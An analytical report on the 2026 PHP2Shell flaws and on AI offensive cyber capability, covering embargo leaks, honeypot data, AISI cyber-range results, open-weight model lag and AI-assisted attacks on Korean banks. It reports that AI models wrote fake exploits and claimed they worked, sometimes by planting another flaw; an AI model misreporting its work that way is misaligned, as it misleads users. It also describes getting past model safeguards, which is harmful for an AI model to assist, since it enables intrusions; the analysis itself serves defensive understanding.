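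| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Chainguard, a software distributor, hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw itself that night | Barnes |
| 17 October | Amazon's earliest sighting of attacks | Riley |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate online | Constantin |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake, then deletes it | Constantin |
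| 20 October, 21:57 | The first suspicious request reaches OffSeq's decoys | OffSeq |
| 21 October, by 07:34 | Hosting companies report attacks to the security firm Patchstack | Recorded Future |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the patch | Barnes |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch to everyone | Daubois |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker breaks into one of GreyNoise's decoys | GreyNoise |

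Mowshowitz writes that the embargo on the fix broke more than six hours early. That is correct for the patch, which Chainguard published 6 hours and 19 minutes before PHP did, but the existence of the flaws had by then been public for most of a day. Daubois describes several leaks on 20 October, including an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News, a screenshot of an exploit tool, the video, and public confirmation by the security firm watchTowr that the flaws were real. One forum user later owned up and said they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

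Whittaker, on the other hand, concludes that the embargo "largely held". This is also fair, because he judges it by whether attackers got what they needed in time for a wave of mass hacks. The secret lasted ten weeks even as more people learned it, and the PHP team knew of no working public exploit when it released the patch. The leaks revealed that PHP had two critical flaws and a little about how they worked, and the last leak revealed the patch.

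Much of the leaked information was wrong, including the severity of 10.0 and the release time. Daubois says the most widely repeated advice was to switch off a particular feature, but according to PHP's notices, that feature mattered only for the stale-address flaw. Anyone who switched it off and left their site open could still have been vulnerable to the out-of-memory flaw. Once the secrecy had partly failed, it made this problem worse, because the people who knew the right stopgap were still keeping quiet about it.

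Because of the leaks, PHP moved its release forward by a day, to 21 October, and announced it on the 20th. Releasing it any sooner would have left many people with no easy way to update, since distributors were still packaging the patch. Site owners therefore spent a night knowing they might be attacked and could prevent it only by taking their sites down. Something Awful shut its forums, and the bookmarking service Pinboard and the art site Fur Affinity went offline. Companies and governments took down hundreds of sites that Wednesday, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. They included 32 British government services, most of which were closed as a precaution, according to Dowling (2026), in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*.

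### The dispute over Chainguard

The essay attributes a first-person account of the early release to Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, but links to a post on X by HackingLZ. The quoted text includes an apology to PHP's maintainers that Barnes also found in a statement Lorenc had posted on LinkedIn, so the words are Lorenc's and the X post appears to be a copy.

The essay's quotation from Lorenc's statement ends before the part that was later disputed. There, Lorenc says that several security vendors had confirmed by Tuesday night that attackers were using exploits, and that the rules for coordinated disclosure allow an early release in such a case. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member who wrote its account of the release, replied that this was false. He wrote that the vendors had reported "people probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had confirmed a success. Lorenc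 also says he notified the disclosure group immediately, while Adermann says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Both could be true if the message went to a group that the PHP team was not reading, but neither man specifies who received it.

Amazon's findings partly support Lorenc, because they suggest that attackers had been active since 17 October. But reports of the findings appeared after the decision, and *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes only "limited success" for the attackers. Barnes argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, since somebody is always probing.

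That seems right as a rule, even though Chainguard's breach of the embargo probably did little harm. Attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws before 07:41, and the first known break-ins on decoys came days later. The objection is mostly about the next embargo. Distributors who expect a competitor to publish early have a reason to publish even earlier, and each early release leaves other distributors' users exposed for longer.

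### Why embargoes are getting harder to keep

An embargo protects people only if no attacker finds the flaw independently. That was a reasonable bet when few people could find such flaws and most of them were busy with other software. Now many teams can use the same few models to search the same program.

Suppose 50 teams are searching a program and each has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in any given week. For all 50 to miss it for four weeks takes 200 misses, each with a probability of 0.98, so the chance is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 2%. PHP's maintainers needed ten weeks, and the chance that nobody finds the flaw in that time is about 1 in 24,000. For the flaw to have even odds of staying secret for ten weeks, each team's weekly chance of finding it would have to be about 0.14%.

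These numbers are invented, and the model is too pessimistic in two ways. It counts every discovery as a failure, but most people who find a flaw report it. If only five of the 50 teams meant harm, the chance that none of those five found the flaw would be 67% over four weeks and 36% over ten. It also treats the searches as independent, but similar AI models tend to find and miss the same flaws, so a flaw is more likely to stay secret than the formula predicts. The same correlation causes discoveries to cluster, for example when a better AI model comes out. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, after a bug report in 2020 and an audit in 2024 had led to nothing.

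Lorenc says Chainguard found the flaw in a single night, using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. But one of the original researchers had told the company that day that something was coming in PHP. Unlike other teams with similar models, Chainguard therefore knew which program to search and that there was something to find. We can't tell how much the hint helped, so the result is not strong evidence for a figure much higher than 2% a week. Nor does it show that an AI model would usually find a flaw like this in one night without a hint.

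If the hint did matter, vague leaks are more dangerous than they used to be. Knowing only that PHP had a critical flaw would once have helped attackers very little, because they would still have had to find it in a huge program. Now they can have a model start searching the program immediately. An organisation that announces an emergency release in advance, as PHP did on 20 October, gives attackers the same hint, although its users also need the warning.

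A patch reveals even more than a rumour does, because anyone who compares the corrected code with the old code can see what was wrong. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before, even when they have only the finished program and not its source code. This is why everyone should get the patch at the same moment, and why PHP's maintainers objected so strongly to a six-hour head start.

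Shortening embargoes, the natural response, would leave less time to get repairs right. PHP's developers proposed their fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, three days before the release. A four-week embargo starting from Calif's report would have expired before they proposed it. Faster repairs are probably the better solution, and AI can help with them, but the delay here came largely from people having to choose between repairs that all had drawbacks. Lorenc calls the present pace "the new normal for the industry" and says Chainguard has been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. At that volume, few can get the attention that PHP2Shell did.

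### Testing the comparison with Y2K

Mowshowitz compares the emergency to Y2K and credits preparation for the mild outcome. A rival explanation is that the flaws were too hard to exploit for the preparation to matter much. Taylor (2026) made this argument in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* on 21 October, about ten hours into the panic.

Taylor found thousands of supposed exploits on GitHub and wrote that none worked against an ordinary copy of PHP. Many came from people who had asked an AI model to write an exploit and believed its report that the exploit worked. In several cases, the model had set up the test server with another serious flaw and broken in through that. Taylor contrasts this with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw that an attacker could use by sending one short line of text. Criminals were exploiting it automatically almost as soon as it became news.

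Dusch also checked several of the exploits shown in screenshots on social media and found that they worked only on specially modified software. Recorded Future describes a researcher who published two alleged exploits and then withdrew the theory behind them. Calif recalls that some fake exploits circulated after Esser's discovery in 2004, but those were traps for whoever ran them, while people who published fake exploits in 2026 often mistakenly believed that they worked.

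Taylor was right that there was no easy exploit, but a difficult one was possible. Calif and Wiz had both demonstrated attacks, and Lorenc says that Chainguard built one with little effort. A skilled team with a good model could build an exploit, but a large crowd of less skilled people with similar models could not, at least on the first day.

Honeypots help to separate the two explanations. GreyNoise leaves some of its decoys vulnerable on purpose, so they show what happened to machines whose owners had done nothing. Its sensors recorded 209,276 exploitation attempts between 21 and 28 October. Only two succeeded, or roughly one in 100,000, though many of the attempts may have hit decoys that were not vulnerable. Both successes came from the same address on the 28th, the first more than six and a half days after the patch. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks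 remain elusive* had reported by 26 October that attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoys, so other attackers may have succeeded slightly sooner.

For about the first five days, then, an unpatched server was fairly safe from ordinary attackers, even if its owner had never heard of PHP2Shell. Preparation can't explain this, because the decoy servers had none. The attackers didn't yet have a method that worked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass attempts did begin soon after the patch, and Riley's headline puts them in the millions by 22 October.

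Decoys are much less informative about skilled attackers, who pick their targets and try to hide their methods from security companies. OffSeq's decoys received no requests with the most recognisable sign of PHP2Shell in the six weeks before 20 October, even though Amazon saw attacks on the 17th. Either the early attackers were few and selective, or they happened to miss OffSeq's small network. Whittaker infers from Amazon's report that the attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws independently. Some of the early traffic might have come from people who had been told about the flaws under embargo and were testing them, although Amazon describes it as exploitation.

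Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries. They compromised 24 firewalls, the devices that control what traffic enters a network, and reached a network linked to the US government. Two days earlier, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added both flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. The count of 24 is tiny compared with the number of servers that run PHP, but it understates the damage because a firewall protects everything behind it and because the count includes only the break-ins that somebody noticed.

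Preparation mattered more as time went on. By 28 October at the latest, at least one attacker had a tool that worked on ordinary targets, but anyone who had already patched was safe from it. Without the weeks of secret work, the distributors would have started packaging the fix only on 21 October, and many owners could still have been waiting for it when the first working attacks arrived. The rules at Cloudflare and similar companies may also have stopped some attacks on unpatched sites.

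It is hard to say how much preparation achieved, because there is no good count of how many servers took the patch, or when. The available figures describe the situation before the release or estimate what would follow. Most likely, the difficulty of the exploit held off mass attacks for most of a week, and preparation let many owners patch in that time. If so, Mowshowitz is right that the work was valuable, but the quiet first days are weak evidence for it. People have had a similar argument about Y2K, because some countries that spent little on repairs also had few failures.

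The Y2K comparison is also too comforting, because programmers then knew the deadline decades ahead and faced no attackers who could try again after failing. Attackers can now keep improving an exploit for as long as vulnerable servers remain online, and better models will help them. People therefore can't rely on the next flaws being as hard to exploit as October's were, and Whittaker gives a similar warning when he writes that "we got lucky".

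### The flaws that followed

After releasing the patch, the PHP team warned on 23 October of another flaw that could allow remote code execution, in the feature that tracks the progress of uploads. It had no patch ready and advised people to switch the feature off, one of the stopgaps it had recommended two days earlier. Dusch told Barnes that the flaw could be exploited only under very particular conditions and was minor compared with the others. A patch for it came nearly four weeks later, in updates that Arghire (2026) calls critical in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. "Minor" and "critical" need not conflict, since an attack can be hard to carry out and still do great damage when it works.

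PHP's *News Archive* (2026) lists new security releases on 19 November for three of its supported series. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that they fixed seven critical flaws that allowed remote code execution, including one left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. Dusch had warned about this when he described the need to find every place where the error occurred. An owner who patched in October but missed the November releases was vulnerable again within a month.

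phpAfterShell followed four days later. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) explains that the flaw arises when something interrupts PHP while it is replacing a visitor's saved data. An attacker who controls the new data could exploit the flaw to run commands. phpAfterShell resembles PHP2Shell because publishing one flaw shows everyone else what kind of mistake to look for, and a model can search for the same mistake throughout the program. Calif had found its own flaws by following up on Esser's.

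This could be good in the long run, if defenders fix such mistakes until few are left. In the meantime, patching takes more work. Site owners who could once treat a critical PHP update as a rare event had to deal with two rounds of them in a month, with a stopgap in between. Large companies have staff for this, but many small sites depend on one person's spare time.

### The sites that nobody will patch

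Greig reports that VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files and websites, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, showed a version so old that the PHP project no longer fixes it. Only 85,000, under 2%, showed the newest release available before the emergency. Many servers hide their version, so the true shares could be higher. But some distributors add fixes to an old version without changing its number, so a server can look more vulnerable than it is. A single address can also host hundreds of websites.

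In the week of the release, Cisco's Talos security group forecast that roughly 50% of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch. This is plausible because someone has to install the update. Some sites belong to people who have died or lost interest. Others depend on old programs that don't work on newer versions of PHP, and their owners can't afford to have them rewritten. If Talos is right, attackers who master the exploit will have targets for years.

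Neglected sites are unlikely to be among the permanent closures that Mowshowitz predicts, because a flaw alone does not take an abandoned site offline. The site stays up until the hosting bill goes unpaid or the host switches it off. Attackers often prefer to keep it running, since they can use it to send spam or infect visitors. The neglected part of the web may therefore become more dangerous without shrinking much, unless hosting companies remove old sites in bulk. If a few large hosts did this, the prediction could come true quickly.

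AI also makes it easier to keep an old site running. According to the Internet Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, its staff got their site back by using Claude to write fixes for the older versions of PHP they run, then tested the result with simulated attacks by AI models on their own machines. A volunteer who looks after an old forum could try something similar, though without the Archive's engineers to check the result. If a site no longer changes, its owner can take the simpler route of saving each page as an ordinary file and no longer running PHP. This keeps the content online and removes the flaws, but the site loses comments, logins and search.

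Attentive owners are the most likely to close a site on purpose, because an owner has to be paying attention to decide that a server is no longer worth defending. Matt Webb, who writes the blog *Interconnected*, decided to shut his servers. His decision alone is little evidence of how many others will follow, but it fits the prediction better than an abandoned site does. For someone who runs a small site as a hobby, each new emergency means another evening of repairs and some risk to visitors if the repairs come late. Such owners could keep closing their sites even if attackers never touch them.

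## How the ability to break into networks reaches attackers

An attacker who uses PHP2Shell can run commands on one web server, but an organisation usually keeps its customer records, its backups and the controls for everything else on other machines, which run different software. To take over the whole network, an intruder has to learn what else is connected, find passwords or further flaws that open the next machine, gain more authority along the way, and avoid detection until the job is done.

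A network is safer when an attacker must complete many steps, because one failure can end the attack. If an attack needs 32 steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all of them is 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3%. A fairly small improvement, to 98% per step, raises that chance to about 52%. The formula is crude, because real intruders can retry a step or find a way around it, but it helps explain why AI models went so quickly from doing parts of an attack to doing all of it.

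Long attacks also used to require several rare skills. An expert in web software may know little about how companies manage their Windows accounts, so a serious intrusion often took a team. An AI agent has a working knowledge of all these subjects. It can write tools it lacks, test ideas all night and go back to an earlier step when a later one fails. The person directing it mostly has to choose a target and pay for the computing.

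### What the range tests found

The best public evidence on whole attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

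In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same success rate and that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 runs. By the formula above, reliability per step must rise from about 96.3% to 98.4% to go from 3 successes to 6. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

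The Last Ones is an easy target, because AISI built a weak path into it and nobody defends it. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has separate Windows systems for corporate work, management and research, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on the machines. AISI did not build a weak path into this one. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and AISI told them only to gain an administrator's control of the research systems.

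| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

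Chance cannot plausibly explain the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, to twelve successes in a row. The model may still fail sometimes, since one that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. Zorz adds that the newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The price may matter as much as the skill. At $168 a run, $100,000 pays for about 600 attempts. At that price, it could be worth attacking a small firm whose data would sell for a few thousand dollars, which hardly justified a week of an expert team's time. Cheap attacks also make intruders less careful, because an attacker who gets thrown out of one network can afford to start on another.

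### How far the result applies to real networks

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured their capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. No security staff watched the range, and no human or AI responded to the break-in. A setup error in the network's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped part of the attack that AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

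All of this made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. But many companies are not well run, and Zero Energy had none of the forgotten old machines or distracted employees that help intruders in practice. AISI also thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference. A model that experiments on a network for 15 hours leaves many traces, and a defender who notices them after the first hour can cut it off. But real defenders may not notice. In August, The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) described a test in which a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency broke into two real organisations with their consent. The testers gained control of central systems at both, and only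 one organisation detected and contained the first intrusion. Two cases are too few to show how often defenders miss an intrusion, but they suggest that a range without defenders is less unrealistic than it sounds.

Models still fail against many hard targets. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real systems. The model solved 86 of 226, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but left 62% unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

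AISI believes Zero Energy supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability but provides much less evidence about the first, which would be more alarming for people who run power stations or phone networks.

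### How attackers get hold of capable models

The simplest source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its maker cannot withdraw it, watch how people use it or ban a criminal. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people who have the weights can often easily undo it. Some developers make little effort to train their models this way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

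On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A full-length run of GLM-5.2 cost about $46, and one of Opus 4.6 cost $85. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost only $1.19 but did not get as far. An attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, but repetition helps only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually fails.

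Kimi K3 came next. The Chinese company Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The Decoder reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, and that its safeguards did not block exploit writing or simulated attacks.

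Moonshot was more careful with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

The cut doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, so in one respect it is larger than it looks. If an attack needed ten tasks like those in the test, with one try at each, the chance of finishing would drop from 37% to 12%. An attacker who could retry would lose much less. Someone with the right material could try to train the missing knowledge back in, but that is probably harder than removing a model's refusals, so this is one of the few precautions that keep some of their effect after the model is downloaded.

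Attackers can also use a closed model through another person's account. A customer with approved access might resell it, or a thief might steal the login details. The requests then appear to come from a customer the AI company already trusts. The company can close the account once it notices the misuse, which it could not do with an open-weight model. The frequency of such misuse is hard to measure because a careful thief behaves like the real customer. Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model privately and the company could not cut off access.

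The remaining attackers sign up under their own or invented names and try to get past the safeguards. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware. The study covers only the people Anthropic caught, and nearly all the activity predates Mythos Preview, but it confirms that attackers get useful work out of models with safeguards before anyone stops them.

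OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests that try to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5%. The improvement helps most against attacks that require many disallowed requests. If an attacker needed answers to five such requests and had one try at each, the chance of getting all five would fall from about 1 in 90 to about 1 in 225,000.

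Attackers can try repeatedly and present an attack as legitimate security testing, so their real odds are much better. But each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to spot the account, and it has trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. These refusals also hinder defenders, because a request to test one's own network can look just like a request to attack somebody else's.

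### What restrictions can delay

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, but that could not stop other companies from building a model as good. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest individual hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, therefore argues that Mythos belongs to a "capability class that is likely to diffuse". It mentions that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress on its own flaw-finding system.

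A staged release gives defenders time, which helps only to the extent that they use it to fix flaws. Mozilla used its head start well. But by early November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the time was running out and maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects.

Under trusted access, a company gives vetted defenders a model with fewer refusals and keeps the stricter version for everyone else. This works best for large organisations with staff to pass the checks and use the model. Volunteers who maintain a widely used program are harder to vet and less able to act on what the model finds. Admitting more of them would protect more software, but it would also create more accounts that could be stolen or misused.

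Governments can also slow a release. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and American rules do not bind Z.ai or Moonshot. Defenders also lose access to a model while it is unavailable.

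Limits on the best models don't stop attackers from learning about flaws from patches. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a newer open-weight model, fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its source code but had not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from a victim. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the result under 29 October. An attacker who does this doesn't need a model that can find flaws, because the defenders have already found them. Shortening the time Mozilla takes to ship a published fix would probably do more against this kind of attack than keeping a stronger model private.

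### Testing the 6-to-12-month window

On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, and at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Adding these lags to the dates of AISI's range results gives a rough idea of when anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability.

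| Ability | Starting date | After 4 months | After 6 to 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a small, weakly defended network | April 2026 | August 2026 | October or November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Taking over a hardened network | November 2026 | March 2027 | May or June 2027 | September 2027 |

This prediction is an inference that neither Epoch AI nor AISI makes. The second row counts from 10 to 13 November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Counting from the release of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, would make every date in the row earlier. With Epoch AI's lag, a start in October would give April or May 2027, and a start in September would give March or April.

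The conference's window runs from mid-April to mid-October 2027 and covers most of the dates in the second row, which makes its timing look reasonable, although attendees may have reached it some other way. The arithmetic only estimates when attackers will get the tools, and the harm could come later or not at all. Anyone who thinks the weaker ability is enough to make the internet severely hostile should have expected trouble before the window opened.

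By November there were signs that open-weight models were roughly on schedule for the first row of the table. GLM 5.3 could write browser exploits, a task at which Mythos Preview had stood out in April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored far higher than K3 on its hacking test. But neither result involves taking over a network. AISI also warns that its lag is weak evidence of whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If that jump is harder to copy than earlier progress was, every date in the table is too early.

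There are some reasons to think it is harder. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so their lag in cybersecurity is longer. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at exploits because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. That would make sense if the stronger models refuse to write exploits, leaving few examples to learn from. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was also almost seven months behind on the ranges, compared with four months on short tasks. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, but one would expect a longer lag on long attacks, where failures multiply.

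The lag in test scores may also differ from the lag in use. The consulting firm Booz Allen tried 18 models on a live network, and only Claude Mythos completed the break-in. A cheap "harness", a program that runs a model and manages its work, then closed the gap (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). If attackers can get the same improvement cheaply, they don't have to wait until a better model is available to download. A skilled human can also take over where a weaker model gets stuck. Attackers who steal or misuse access to a closed model face no such lag.

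Criminals also need time to learn the new tools, find computers powerful enough to run the largest models, and turn access to a network into money without getting caught. Many already make money in other ways, such as tricking employees into giving up passwords, and may be in no hurry to change. By the time an open-weight model can do what GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, some networks will have better patches and AI tools watching for intruders.

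It is unclear which effect is larger. The lag in use is probably shorter than six months for governments and the best criminal groups, who can combine models with their own experts, and longer for ordinary criminals. If so, hacking would increase gradually, starting with selected victims, and there may be no single month when it surges.

### What officials and AI companies expect

Several official warnings before the conference also gave a timeline of months. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that on 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that advanced AI would probably increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote.

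An open letter followed on 27 August. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that more than 100 people signed it, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences before attackers could use AI against targets ranging from hospitals to technology firms. The phrase fits the idea of a lag between closed and open-weight models, but it gives no date, so nobody could score it as a forecast. The signatories know the models better than almost anyone, but they also sell AI, including AI for defence, and such a warning is good for that business.

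The NCSC, which published its annual review on 3 November, was closer to the conference's view than one might expect from a government agency. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He attributed this to attackers' new ability to find and use old, tolerated flaws on a huge scale, rather than to AI creating new kinds of attack. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the discovery of flaws. In the review's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

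NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* gives more precise predictions, looking ahead to 2028. It uses the fixed vocabulary of British intelligence assessments, in which "likely" means a probability of about 55 to 75%, "highly likely" about 80 to 90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. Horne's "real prospect" is not on that scale. Whitehouse (2026) quotes the main judgements in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. Many systems will almost certainly remain vulnerable to AI tools by 2028, and Russia, China and other states are highly likely to use such tools routinely by then. Attackers are likely to use AI against known flaws in the ageing technology of critical infrastructure.

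The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that, by 2028, criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure in the UK. In a ransomware attack, intruders lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. One such attack would fulfil this prediction, but the conference forecast requires damage across much of the internet, so it could be wrong even if everything in the NCSC's report is right. In an earlier assessment, covering the period to 2027, the NCSC said AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective, and attacks more frequent and intense. In the newer report, it also expects states to use AI routinely for sophisticated attacks.

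These warnings are not fully independent of one another. The NCSC belongs to the Five Eyes group, helped AISI with Zero Energy, and relies partly on the AI companies for knowledge of their models. But it also sees classified intelligence, which the people at a small conference probably had not seen.

The NCSC published its predictions to 2028 before AISI announced the Zero Energy results. On 1 December, the day of the announcement, Peter Haigh responded for the agency in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, writing that the progress of AI models is changing the risk for all organisations. The agency didn't give any of its predictions a new date, but the results are a reason to expect some of them to come true earlier in the period.

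## What attackers did with AI in autumn 2026

Attackers used AI without waiting for a model that could take over a hardened network. In early October 2026 somebody used an AI tool called Artex against a series of South Korean banks, and by late November investigators suspected that attackers had also used it in a breach at American intelligence agencies. Artex is a harness for penetration testing, in which testers attack an organisation's network, with permission, to find weak points. Chinese developers wrote it, anyone can copy it, and it works with models from several companies.

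Judging whether an AI-driven surge had begun requires separating the attacks that used AI from those that only happened at the same time. No one has shown that the autumn's largest theft used AI.

### South Korea's banks

The evidence of AI use is strongest for the Korean attacks. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the security firm CrowdStrike observed the attacker's instructions to the AI, which were in Chinese. The attacker apparently ran Artex mostly on V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Recorded instructions are much stronger evidence than an attack's speed, because an ordinary script might also be fast. But the instructions may cover only some of the break-ins, and in mid-October regulators were still investigating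 whether the same group was behind all of them.

CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be one Chinese-speaking person motivated by money. In one session, this person asked the AI to draft a résumé for a security researcher, gave a birth date that implied an age of 19, and then changed the age to 26. These details may be false, and most of the 28 internet addresses that police linked to the attacks served to hide the attacker's tracks. A 19-year-old attacker would fit a remark that the cryptographer Matthew Green made before the PHP emergency. Heer (2026), in *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet*, reports Green's view that the internet is "dry tinder", saved only because "teenagers haven't found the matches yet".

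*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that regulators had counted 16 affected firms by 14 October, up from seven at first. The firms included four banks, four savings banks and a federation of credit cooperatives, along with other lenders, payment firms and cryptocurrency businesses. The attacks exposed about 100,000 records containing names, contact details and national registration numbers. Regulators found no sign that anyone had obtained account or card numbers.

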